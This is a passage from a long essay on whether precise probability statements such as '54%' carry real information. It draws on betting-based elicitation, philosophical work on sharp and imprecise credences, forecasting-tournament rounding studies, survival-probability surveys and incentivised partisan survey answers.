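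A quicker method is to ask the person for her price and then draw another price at random between $0 and $100. If the drawn price is lower than hers, she buys the ticket at the drawn price. Otherwise she buys nothing. She does best by naming the price at which she is indifferent between buying and not buying, because her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays.

But she loses very little by naming a slightly wrong price. Suppose her credence is 54% and she says $50. The error matters only if the drawn price falls between $50 and $54, which happens 4% of the time. She then misses a ticket worth $54 to her that would have cost $52 on average. Her expected loss is 4% of $2, or 8 cents. In general, the expected loss is $100 × (*r* − *p*)²/2, where *p* is her credence and *r* is the credence she reports.

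If the experimenter instead pays her $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, she expects to lose twice as much by misreporting, which is $100 × (*r* − *p*)². The table shows both losses for a person whose credence is exactly 54%.

| She says | Expected loss, Brier payment | Expected loss, random price |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $12.96 | $6.48 |
| 60% | 36 cents | 18 cents |
| 50% | 16 cents | 8 cents |
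| 55% | 1 cent | 0.5 cents |
| 54.37% | 0.14 cents | 0.07 cents |

These sums have to be worth the effort of getting the number right. For somebody who earns $15 an hour, the 16 cents at stake between 50% and 54% is 38 seconds' pay, so it isn't worth her spending even a minute deciding between them. The difference between 54% and 54.37% is worth about a seventh of a cent, or a third of a second's pay, and saying "point three seven" takes longer than that.

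Higher stakes can reveal her degree of belief more precisely, but each further digit needs stakes a hundred times as large, because the loss grows with the square of the error. For an error of one percentage point to cost her a dollar, the Brier payment needs a scale of $10,000. For a tenth of a point it needs $1 million, and for a hundredth $100 million. Ramsey may have had a similar feeling about his theory. He didn't work out its mathematics in full because he thought this would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two.

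Small errors in a probability matter more to people who make the same kind of bet very often. A bookmaker who used 50% instead of 54% on a million $100 tickets, at random prices, would lose about $80,000. The bookmaker therefore has good reason to find out which figure is right, although a dinner guest has almost none.

Stakes also can't show whether someone had an exact credence before she was asked, because anyone who has to name a price will name one. If she says $54 now but would have said $51 or $57 ten minutes later, the $54 is a real price that she may have to pay, but it doesn't reveal a credence she already had. An experimenter could look for such variation by asking her again later, if she has forgotten her first answer.

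### Good reasons to refuse a good bet

Nobody can settle a bet on whether a medieval king was murdered if the evidence is gone. An experimenter can still ask someone what she would pay for a ticket that pays out if he was murdered, supposing an infallible judge were going to announce the answer tonight. Imagining the bet may help her think about how sure she is. But she risks no money by answering, and nobody can check her answer, just as with her original 54%.

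Other bets can be settled, but the winner can't collect. Someone who expects the world to end within ten years can't gain from a ticket that pays out when it does. One way round this is to pay her $100 today and have her return $200 in ten years if the world is still there. But that is also a loan at about 7% a year, and someone happy to borrow at that rate will take the money even if she isn't worried about the world ending. To infer her credence from her choice, an observer has to know her attitude to borrowing very precisely.

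Rebonato's friend had another good reason to refuse, although he didn't mention it. The man offering him such attractive odds had studied the figures, and the friend hadn't. An offer to bet is evidence about the claim. Suppose a stranger offers to sell a woman a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true, and she thinks the claim is 54% likely. She also thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that he knows the answer, in which case he would sell her the ticket only if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, his offer lowers her credence to about 51%. If he asks for $52, she will refuse, and an onlooker will wrongly conclude that she was less than 54% sure before the offer.

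*Shady Gambles* (2008) answers this worry by restricting the kind of bet. If a trustworthy random process sets the terms, the offer gives the bettor no evidence about the claim, and she can safely act on a precise credence. Drawing the price at random achieves this, provided she trusts the draw. But in ordinary life other people choose which bets to offer, so those bets are poor tools for measuring a credence to within a few points.

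A commenter on that post raised risk. If each extra dollar matters less to a person than the one before, she can reasonably turn down a bet that would make her money on average. Suppose she has $1,000, and doubling it would be exactly as good for her as halving it would be bad. If she is 54% sure of a claim, she will pay at most $52.75 for the $100 ticket and won't sell one for less than $55.24. With a $1,000 ticket, she will buy only below about $417 and sell only above about $652, so her bets could make her look 42% sure or 65% sure.

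The usual remedy is to keep the stakes small compared with what the person owns, but small stakes give her no reason to work out the second digit of her degree of belief. For a rich person, stakes could be large enough to hold her attention and still small compared with her wealth, though a few cents seem even less likely to interest her. Ramsey proposed measuring the stakes by how much the person values them rather than in money. This works in theory, but somebody then has to measure how much she values them to within a few per cent as well.

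Making some bets changes whether the claim being bet on is true. *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* reports an example from Eriksson and Rabinowicz in which a person is offered a bet that she will not have made a bet during a certain period. Even if she is 99% sure that she won't have made one, she shouldn't pay anything for this bet, because buying it would make the claim false.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that a credence can't simply be a tendency to bet. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences, so no bet appeals to him. He still finds some things more likely than others, and so seems to have credences. They conclude that credence is a basic notion that can't be defined in terms of anything else.

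This seems right as an objection to defining degrees of belief by bets, but it is a weaker objection to measuring them that way, since few speakers are monks. People use thermometers without believing that temperature is the height of a column of mercury, and they know that leaving one in the sun distorts the reading. Nadia's manager needs to know how large the distortions in a bet are, and several of those described above amount to two or three percentage points or more at ordinary stakes. He can use a bet to tell whether her confidence is nearer 50% or 90%, but he would need an unusually careful one to tell 54% from 51%.

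### Betting exactly without believing exactly

Even without any of these distortions, a precise bet might not come from a precise credence. Pruss (2021), in *Credences and decision-theoretic behavior*, considers the claim that exactly two of the last six coin tosses in the world came up heads. Of the 64 possible sequences of six tosses, 15 contain exactly two heads, so the probability is 15/64, or 23.4375%. Pruss doubts that his credence is that precise, but having done the calculation, he would bet precisely according to 15/64, as long as the amounts were small.

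He then supposes that he never works out the fraction. When somebody offers him a gamble that pays $19 if the claim is true, he puts the formula straight into his calculation and gets a value of $4.45. He could do this so mechanically that he never notices that $4.45 is about a quarter of $19. His bets would fit a credence of 15/64 perfectly, but he might have no view on whether the claim is more likely than not.

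In the last version of Pruss's example, he has estimated the fraction in his head, got it badly wrong, and come to think it is about three quarters. When asked, he says the claim is probably true, but when offered a bet, he does the calculation and bets as if the claim were probably false. Pruss thinks his real credence in this case is about three quarters, and that his perfectly rational betting is "something else altogether".

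A supporter of the betting account could reply that the man has the lower credence and describes himself wrongly. But his mistaken estimate would presumably also guide him whenever he acted without doing the sum, so it seems more natural to say that he has two ways of answering the question and hasn't noticed that they disagree. A reader of the post suggested calling the formula his "implicit credence", even if he doesn't know its value. Pruss points out that the man could just as well type the question into a computer and bet according to its answer, which clearly needn't be his credence.

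The junior analyst who reported her firm's 54% was in this position. If she also bet at 54%, her manager would learn that she relies on the model, but not whether her own feeling about the merger is any more definite than "very likely".

Exact bets don't prove that the bettor has an exact degree of belief. Most people who say 54% at dinner have no formula for it, so it is unclear where the second digit would come from.

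### Whether anybody has a credence of exactly 54%

Elga quotes opponents of sharp credences, including James Joyce, who calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Joyce also says that sharp degrees of belief are psychologically unrealistic. Isaac Levi goes further and thinks that clear, cool reflection on the evidence may sometimes lead a person to make no determinate probability judgement.

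An imprecise degree of belief is usually represented by a range of probabilities. For someone with little evidence about a claim, the range might run from 10% to 80%. She should take a bet if it looks good at every probability in the range and refuse it if it looks bad at every one. If it looks good at some and bad at others, she may take it or refuse it.

Elga's argument against this uses two bets on the same claim, which the person gets one straight after the other:

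- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to win $5. At a probability *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A is good if *p* is below 60% and bet B is good if *p* is above 40%, so every exact credence makes at least one of them attractive. But for the person whose range runs from 10% to 80%, bet A is worth −$5 at 80% and bet B is worth −$7.50 at 10%. She may therefore refuse both, though Elga thinks that no rational person who knew both offers were coming would do so.

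Defenders of imprecise credences could give her a stricter rule, such as acting on the midpoint of her range. Her midpoint is 45%, so she takes both bets, but the rule also requires her to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. Elga asks how evidence too thin to justify an exact credence can justify an exact price.

His argument against letting her refuse both bets is strong, but it doesn't obviously give her an exact credence. She can take both bets because together they guarantee $5, which she can see without having any opinion about the claim. If she is offered only one of them, she is as undecided as before.

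The difference between the two views matters little to a listener in practice. If Joyce is right, a speaker with scattered evidence who says "54%" has picked one point from a range, and "somewhere between 40 and 65" would be a more honest answer. The ends of that range also seem too exact, which may be why Sturgeon prefers to speak of fuzzy attitudes. If Elga is right, the speaker's confidence ought to have a definite second digit, but her stating one is no evidence that it does.

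Richard Holton doubts that people have credences at all. He thinks that creatures with limited memory and time have to simplify, so mostly they just believe things. When they can't settle on a belief, they treat two outcomes as live possibilities and plan for both, usually without giving either a number. He accepts that people have beliefs about probabilities, such as that there is a one-in-six chance of rolling a four. But he regards these as ordinary beliefs about chances, which people handle slowly and badly, much as they handle arithmetic.

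Part of Holton's evidence comes from psychology. In one set of experiments, people who had read that an animal was probably a dog and people who had read that it was a dog gave similar estimates of how likely it was to chew slippers, even though the first group remembered the "probably". In another, fewer than one in ten experienced physicians could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer when they got the figures as probabilities, but around half could when they got the same figures as numbers of women. Holton argues that if people reasoned with degrees of belief, the probability version should be easier, since it gives them exactly the degrees they need.

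The mammogram result is suggestive but not decisive, because reading "5%" in a question may not give anyone a 5% credence of the kind that might guide them when crossing a road. His remarks about betting are more convincing. He admits that an imaginary bet can bring out something like a credence, because it requires nothing else of the person. A real bet requires her to find out the result and claim her winnings, so it can be rational to avoid one with a slim expected gain, which seems clearly right at 8 cents a ticket.

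On Holton's view, speakers who say 54%, 60% and 90% may all have the same attitude, since each takes both outcomes seriously. A listener can learn something from the digits only if the speaker also has a separate belief about the probability.

In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) think that a credence just is a belief about chance, so to be 54% confident of rain is to believe that the chance of rain is 54%. By "chance" they mean evidential probability, which is how well some body of evidence supports a claim. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to toss a double-headed or a double-tailed coin next. After the first toss, the result of the second is settled, but the evidential probability that it will be heads is still one half for anyone who hasn't seen the first.

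This means "54%" can be wrong even if the speaker is sincere. Buchanan and Dogramaci say a listener should judge it by her own evidence, so if her evidence supports 60%, she should regard 54% as false. The second digit then has a clear but demanding meaning, because the evidence has to support 54% rather than 53% or 55%. They allow that the evidence may sometimes not support any exact figure, as with whether it will be raining in Paris in exactly 100 years. Someone who says 54% about a question like that may be making a precise claim when there is no precise fact for it to match.

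A well-known objection to this view concerns a woman called Amy, and Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability*, tries to answer it. Amy knows that the post office has delivered her package if and only if a certain enormous prime number, 2 multiplied by itself 82,589,933 times minus 1, ends in 1 or 3. She knows enough arithmetic for her evidence to settle the matter, so the evidential probability of delivery is either 0 or 100%, and she knows that too. But she hasn't done the calculation, and so she would bet on delivery at even odds. She seems to have a credence of 50% without believing that the probability is 50%. (The last digits of powers of two go 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat, so the prime ends in 1 and Amy has her package.)

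Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* 50% without believing it. To accept something is to rely on it for some purpose, as engineers rely on Newton's laws while knowing that Einstein's are more accurate. He compares Amy to Zelda, a diner whose calculations of the right tip keep alternating between $45 and $55. Her parking meter is running out, so she settles on $50, although she is sure it is wrong. He leaves open whether accepting a probability counts as having a credence, and thinks his defence works either way.

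Zelda's $50 seems a good model for many casual percentages. A speaker who says 54% may have picked that figure because she needed one for the conversation, and she may be prepared to act or even bet on it. Her listener learns roughly how confident she is. But when Zelda divides her bill, it makes no difference to anyone whether she picks $50 or $51, and she would be surprised if a companion asked her to defend the choice.

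### Staking a reputation instead of money

People seldom bet money on what they say, but Katja Grace points out in *Reputation bets* that they stake their reputations all the time. Anyone who says it's raining will look odd if it isn't, and anyone who recommends a book will go down in a friend's opinion if the friend hates it.

Such a stake can be enough to make a free statement useful. In one of Grace's examples, every restaurant seems to be shut and two people are about to go home, when one promises that the sushi place will be open. The other wouldn't have checked before, but now thinks it's worth the walk. The speaker has a reason to be right because they will both soon find out whether it is open. Grace adds that the stake also works for other claims whose truth the listener will usually learn, such as whether there is ice cream in the freezer.

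Staking one's reputation on a claim works less well as a bet when the listener is as likely to be ignorant or biased as the speaker. Grace's example is the claim that removing height restrictions on buildings would improve life in a city. Someone who says this at a party is betting on whether the other guests will agree, rather than on whether it is true. A guest who says that a medieval king was 54% likely to have been murdered can lose face only if the others dislike the answer or dislike people who give percentages in conversation.

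Even when the truth comes out quickly, concern for reputation gives a speaker little reason to get the second digit right. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the right probability of the sushi place being open was 54% or 60%, and then finds it open. The chance that 60% was the better figure rises from 50% to about 53%, which is hardly enough to change anyone's opinion of the speaker. She would have risked far more of her reputation by saying 95%, because she would look foolish if the restaurant were closed, whereas 54% seems reasonable either way.

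## Whether exact probabilities match outcomes better than rounded ones

A speaker may get the second digit right even when she has no reason to. Events she calls 54% likely might happen slightly more often than events she calls 50% likely, even if nobody pays her and she thinks for only two seconds. Researchers can test this without knowing what she believes or wants, by rounding forecasts with known outcomes and checking whether the Brier scores get worse.

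### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

American intelligence agencies encourage their analysts to write "likely" or "very unlikely" instead of giving percentages. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". He thought numbers give a false impression of precision, since the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way.

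Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They answered in percentages and could revise their answers until a question closed. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some an hour's training in subjects such as base rates. Each year it named the best 2% "superforecasters".

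Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category:

- Two categories stand for phrases such as "we judge that", which tell the reader only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not.
- Three categories stand for low, moderate and high confidence. Everything from 67% to 100% becomes 83.3%.
- Seven categories stand for the official lists of phrases. The researchers tried seven equal ones and also the official version of 2015, which has narrower categories at the two ends.

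For each question, they calculated a group's average Brier score before and after rounding. A rise from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, meant that rounding had made the group 25% less accurate. They counted each question once, however many people had answered it, because forecasts of the same election are not independent pieces of evidence. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over all questions, with the median in brackets.

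| Group | Average Brier score, unrounded | Seven categories (official) | Seven (equal) | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

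Every group lost accuracy at every level of rounding. Rounding to two or three categories is clearly too coarse, even for people with no training. With seven categories, ordinary forecasters lost only about 1%, and the median loss of 0.2% for untrained individuals was too small to distinguish from zero.

The enormous losses for superforecasters come partly from dividing by very small numbers. Suppose one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. Her score is 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal categories changes her 2% to 7.1% and her score to 0.0051, which is nearly 13 times as large but only about 0.005 points higher. The medians better show how much rounding usually worsened these forecasters' scores.

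### Easy questions and the middle of the scale

To check whether precision helped only with near-certain forecasts on questions that were almost settled, Friedman and colleagues measured the loss from rounding separately in each of the seven equal categories. The results are symmetrical, because a 10% chance that something happens is a 90% chance that it doesn't.

| Original forecast | Everyone: average loss | Median | Superforecasters: average loss | Median |
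|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The minus sign in the first row means that on the typical question, rounding slightly improved the most extreme forecasts. This makes sense if ordinary people say 0% or 1% too readily, since rounding moves those forecasts to 7%. The effect was stronger under the logarithmic scoring rule, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so mistaken near-certainty is penalized very severely. Everywhere else on the scale, rounding made scores worse under both rules.

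The last row applies to a speaker who says 54%. Its losses are small even for superforecasters, but rounding numbers this close to 50% could hardly produce large ones. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 54% and somebody rounds it to 50%, her expected score worsens from 0.2484 to 0.25, a loss of 0.6%. At 56% the loss would be 1.5%. An observed loss of 1% to 2% is therefore about as large as anyone could expect, and it suggests that people's departures from 50% in this range did contain information.

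The table is also evidence against Lowenthal's objection. Rounding to seven equal categories turns both 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 into 64%, and rounding in that part of the scale worsened scores by 2.3% on average for all forecasters and by 7% for superforecasters. Events tended to happen more often when the forecasters felt greater conviction, so a reader who learned only "likely" was missing information, even if Lowenthal is right that the forecasters were relying on gut feeling.

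How far ahead forecasters looked made little difference to the value of precision. On average, they answered 76 days before a question closed. The researchers separated out 109,240 easy forecasts, those within five percentage points of certainty and made less than two weeks before the closing date, and split the rest into three equal groups by time remaining. The pattern was broadly the same in each. None of these questions ran for many years, though, so the results can't show how much precision is worth in forecasts of, say, human extinction.

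There are two other reasons for caution. First, everyone in the tournament answered in numbers, so rounding only approximates the use of words. It leaves out the further harm done when a reader misunderstands the words, as President Kennedy did with "a fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Second, people rarely used the whole scale. Multiples of ten made up 49% of the forecasts, and other multiples of five another 25%. The comparison was therefore mostly between seven categories and about 21, which is good evidence on whether it helps to distinguish 60% from 70%, but very little evidence on whether it helps to distinguish 54% from 55%.

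### Looking for the last useful digit

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories a forecaster needs before rounding causes no detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed 11.3, which means steps of about nine percentage points. Their statistical model gives about 3.5 for an ordinary forecaster of average skill. Training and teamwork were associated with higher numbers, while education, numeracy and thinking style made no clear difference. Forecasters who had answered more questions also had higher numbers, but the researchers acknowledge that this may only be because small losses are easier to detect in a longer record.

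Collins, in *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, cites the book's finding that people who stick to multiples of ten are less accurate than people who use multiples of five, who are less accurate than people who use single percentages. *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* found something similar among American economic forecasters. More than half of their probabilities that the economy would shrink in the current quarter were multiples of ten, and those who rounded more were less accurate. But this may be because worse forecasters round more. In the Good Judgment data, people who avoided multiples of ten did not lose more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded than others of equal skill. A listener who hears "54%" may therefore have some reason to think the speaker is a careful forecaster, but no reason to think the 4 adds information.

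A different method comes from niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, who thinks rounding is a poor tool. It treats 96% and 99.99999% as neighbours, although the first allows for one failure in 25 and the second for one in ten million. In a small set of forecasts it can also help by luck, as when 75% becomes 77% and the event then happens. The proposed alternative works like this:

1. Turn each probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Equal steps then multiply the odds by equal amounts, so there is plenty of room between 96% and 99.99999%.
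2. Add a random amount of noise to each forecast, as likely to be upwards as downwards.
3. Turn the results back into probabilities and score them by the logarithmic rule, repeating this many times and taking the average.
4. Widen the noise until the average score has dropped by 0.01. The width at that point is the precision of the set, and a smaller width means finer forecasts.

The noise widths were between 1.2 and 1.5 for four sets of forecasts: those from the Good Judgment Project, its prediction markets, and two public forecasting websites. The post labels the units as bits, but its worked example uses natural logarithms. On that scale, noise with a width of 1.2 can move a forecast of 54% anywhere from 39% to 68%. This might suggest that differences smaller than about 15 points don't matter.

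That conclusion would be a mistake, because the procedure gives the same answer whether or not the forecasts were any good. A forecast of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and if noise either doubles or halves those odds, the forecast becomes 88.9% or 66.7%. If the event happens, the unrounded forecast scores −0.223 and the two noisy ones average −0.262. If it doesn't happen, the figures are −1.609 and −1.648. The noise lowers the average score by 0.038 in both cases, and at every other starting probability, too, the drop is the same whether or not the event happens. Shuffling all the outcomes at random would therefore give the same precision. The widths of 1.2 to 1.5 measure how close the forecasts were to 0 or 100%.

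One reader of *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* came close to this objection by wondering whether the graphs would look any different for perfectly calibrated forecasts. Another pointed out that the permitted drop of 0.01 is arbitrary. Scoring the noisy forecasts by the Brier rule would avoid the first problem, since the effect of noise on the score would then depend on what happened, but the permitted drop would still be arbitrary.

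The second reader also described an urn holding 52 marbles, 17 of them red. Alice has counted them and says that the chance of drawing a red one is 32.69230769%. Bob says the same because he feels like it. They get the same score whichever marble is drawn. Outcomes can expose Bob only if he does this repeatedly, and even then it may take a very long time.

### How many answers it would take

Suppose Grace's friends have written down every occasion on which she said 54%, and want to know whether those things really happen more than half the time. They would like only a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of finding a difference that is. To tell a rate of *p*₁ from a rate of *p*₀ under those conditions, they need about

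*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

settled questions. The number grows with the square of the precision they want, just as the stakes did in a bet.

| Rates to tell apart | Settled questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | about 50 |
| 50% and 60% | about 190 |
| 54% and 60% | about 540 |
| 50% and 54% | about 1,200 |
| 54% and 55% | about 19,500 |
| 54% and 54.37% | about 140,000 |

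With 600 statements, 54% would be two sampling errors away from 50%, and Grace's friends would have only about an even chance of finding the difference. She must also have said exactly 54% on all 1,200 occasions. The Good Judgment tournament had 380 questions in total, and its average participant made about 485 forecasts, including revisions, spread over the entire scale.

A rounding test uses the record more efficiently, because it checks all of Grace's digits together. If she is perfectly calibrated to the last decimal place and her credences are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, rounding them to the nearest 10% worsens her Brier score by 0.0008 per question on average. But the difference between her rounded and unrounded scores varies by chance by about 0.024 from one question to the next, so she would need roughly 6,000 settled questions to show that rounding worsens her score. At one question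 a day, that would take 17 years. Showing the same for rounding to the nearest 5% would take about 25,000 questions, or 68 years.

An individual's record therefore almost never shows whether the last digit of her probabilities makes them more accurate.

### Giving the exact figure anyway

Lewis's summary of the tests, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, is that superforecasters do detectably worse when their forecasts are rounded to the nearest ten but not to the nearest five, and that other people show no detectable loss even at the nearest ten. Some people conclude that most of us should round. Lewis thinks they are misreading the tests, because the smaller losses are real but too small for the tests to detect. Grace's 17 years suggest that he is right about the tests. The measured losses also grow steadily with the coarseness of the rounding and the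 skill of the forecaster, which fits his view.

His main argument is that rounding is harmless only if people have a fixed set of confidence levels, all at round numbers, and any variation between them is meaningless. That seems very unlikely. If someone hesitates between 10% and 15%, leans towards 10%, and says 12%, rounding her answer removes the evidence that she hesitated. The last digit can be slightly informative even if she can't reliably tell 42% from 43%, as long as the things she puts at 43% happen even slightly more often than the things she puts at 42%.

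Rounding improved ordinary forecasters' most extreme answers, so Lewis overstates his case when he says that it definitely shouldn't make forecasts more accurate. It helped because it happened to move overconfident people's answers away from 0 and 100%, a correction they could make without rounding. In the middle of the scale, his argument seems sound. If Grace's answer varies between 54% and 60% from one hour to the next, rounding doesn't remove that variation and usually adds a second error.

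Measured by the Brier score, Grace loses little by rounding. If she has the evenly spread, perfectly calibrated credences described above, she would score 0.25 by always saying 50%, 0.1675 by rounding to the nearest 10%, and 0.1667 by giving her exact credence. The first digit gets her 99% of the possible improvement, and all the later digits together add the last 1%. Lewis says that rounding whole percentages to tens destroys half the information, which is correct if information is measured by counting digits.

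Lewis replies that even a tiny improvement is better than none when precision takes no extra effort. He imagines an official deciding whether to pay for famine prevention in South Sudan, who guesses that the chance of famine this year is 12%. If she rounds that to 10%, everything she calculates from it will be off by a sixth. A critic might say she shouldn't trust a decision that depends on the difference between 10% and 12%. Lewis agrees that she should try to find out more, but says that if she can't, she should still use 12% because it is her best guess.

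A listener who hears "12%" may think she has done a careful study. Lewis would therefore have her add how resilient the figure is, meaning how far she expects it to move. She could say, "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by six points." This separates the two people who both gave an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of heads. The one who has seen a thousand tosses would expect ten more to hardly change her estimate, while the other would expect hers to change a lot. Rounding would not have separated them, since 50% is already round.

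A listener can check the second number without ever learning the answer to the original question, an advantage Lewis mentions only in passing. Nobody will find out whether a medieval king was murdered, but if a dinner guest says "54%, and an afternoon in the library would probably move me by 20 points," she can spend the afternoon there and report her new estimate. If she comes back at 55%, and overestimates the change in the same way on most other subjects, she is wrong about how resilient her opinions are. The check isn't perfect, because she chooses both numbers and could move by 20 points just to be consistent. It also doesn't show that either 54% or her later estimate is accurate.

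Lewis doesn't want people to talk like this all the time. Someone going into town can say he'll be back in a quarter of an hour or so.

### Answers that nobody scores

The tournament forecasters knew they were being scored. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes the tournaments as competitions in which participants forecast the same events and organisers judged them by criteria fixed in advance. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) think that such strong incentives bring out abilities that laboratory studies of typical performance would miss. The tournaments are therefore good evidence of how well people can forecast, but not of how well they normally do.

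The Health and Retirement Study is a better guide to the normal case. This survey has interviewed thousands of older Americans every two years since 1992, and it asks them how likely they are to live to 75 and to 85. Nobody pays them for accuracy or tells them how well they did. *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (Hurd and McGarry, 2002) examines the first two rounds, when most respondents were in their fifties or early sixties. They answered on a scale from 0 to 10 in the first round and from 0 to 100 in the second. In each round, more than 97% gave a number for living to 75.

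The answers clearly contained information. At the first interview, people who lived to the second had rated their chances of survival about 1.5 times as high as those who died had. Since the average answer for living to 75 was about 65%, and most people survived, those who died must have averaged roughly 43%. People whose health went from excellent to poor lowered their estimates of reaching 75 by an average of 24 points, compared with six for those who went from fair to poor and less than two for those who stayed in excellent health. Elder (2007), in *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study*, found that the answers predicted deaths even after accounting for how people described their own health.

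Their calibration was less impressive. These are the averages from the first round, next to what life tables (official statistics on death rates by age) implied for people like them:

| | Live to 75: survey | Life table | Live to 85: survey | Life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64.5% | 67.7% | 42.7% | 34.9% |
| Women | 66.3% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 43.8% |
| Men | 62.2% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 24.2% |

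The average estimate of the chance of living to 75 was off by only three points, partly because women were too pessimistic and men too optimistic. Women are about 15 points more likely than men to reach 75, but their average answers differed by only four points. Hurd and McGarry suggest that people judge by the deaths of both men and women around them and don't adjust enough for their own sex.

Elder found a further problem by comparing each person's stated chances of reaching 75 and 85. If the risk of dying were the same every year, a 65-year-old with a 70% chance of reaching 75 would have a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of reaching 85. The true chance must be lower, because the risk rises steeply with age. In 1992, a man's yearly risk was under 2% at 65 and over 12% at 85. Yet of 817 people aged 65, 46% gave a chance of reaching 85 at least as high as a constant risk would imply. They may have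 turned a rough sense of being healthy or unhealthy into a number twice, choosing a slightly lower number the second time.

The exact digits seem even less informative. About half of all the answers on living to 75 were 0, 50 or 100, and Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010) noted that the rest cluster heavily on multiples of five and ten. De Bresser (2016) reports that the answer scale affects how finely people state their chances of survival. A survey designer who offers 101 options instead of 11 may therefore get more precise numbers even if people's opinions are no more precise.

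An answer of 50 is especially hard to interpret. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who say "50" mean that they have no idea, much as they might say "fifty-fifty" in conversation. If so, the survey's high response rate is misleading, because some of those who answered were in effect declining to. In Hurd and McGarry's data, 10% of people put their chance of living to 75 at 50% both times. Presumably some of them thought their chances were even and others didn't want to think about it.

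A 50 is more likely to be a real estimate if it comes from someone who answers 35 and 80 elsewhere than from someone who always answers 50. Elder describes an index of precision that Gábor Kézdi and Robert Willis built from many of the survey's probability questions, which gives people lower scores for answering 0, 50 or 100.

Scoring probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the survey and the tournament. The forecasters were volunteers, mostly graduates, who could look things up and revise their answers, and their questions closed within months, whereas the survey asked people in their fifties about events up to 35 years away. But the survey is closer to ordinary conversation, and there a single person's number seems about as informative as a choice between "poor", "middling" and "good", perhaps with a step or two in between. Someone who gives herself an 80% chance of reaching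 75 is probably healthier than someone who says 40%, but nothing in these results would justify treating 54% as different from 50% or 60%.

Averages can support finer comparisons, because individual quirks partly cancel out. With about 9,000 people answering, the average chance they gave of living to 85 had a sampling error of only 0.3 points, so Hurd and McGarry could measure small differences between groups. But that average was nearly eight points higher than the life table's figure.

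## Paying for honest answers, with and without a known outcome

The people in the retirement survey gained nothing by thinking hard about their answers, but probably few of them had a reason to say something they didn't believe. People more often have such a reason when the question is political. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, mostly under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president. In a 1988 national election survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved since 1980, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

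The other Democrats may have believed what they said. Or they may have given an answer that made Reagan look bad, either knowing it was wrong or having no idea of the truth. Since the unemployment rate is public, researchers can pay people for getting such facts right and see whether the gap between the parties shrinks.

### Two dollars for a correct answer

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, did this in two national online surveys, both while George W. Bush was president. The 2004 survey was completed by 618 people and the 2008 survey by 1,511. Each asked five factual questions about subjects such as unemployment, the federal debt and the number of people without health insurance. Respondents could not choose "don't know", and a time limit gave them little opportunity to look up answers.

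In 2004, some people chosen at random earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one random group earned $2 for each correct answer, and another earned nothing extra but read an appeal, partly in red letters, saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could.

Prior and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether they suited the respondent's party. With Bush in office, a Republican made a convenient error by understating an economic problem, and a Democrat made one by overstating it. The researchers measured partisan bias as the percentage of convenient errors minus the percentage of inconvenient ones:

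| Group | Convenient errors | Correct | Inconvenient errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys, no incentive | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Both surveys, paid | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| 2008 only, no incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
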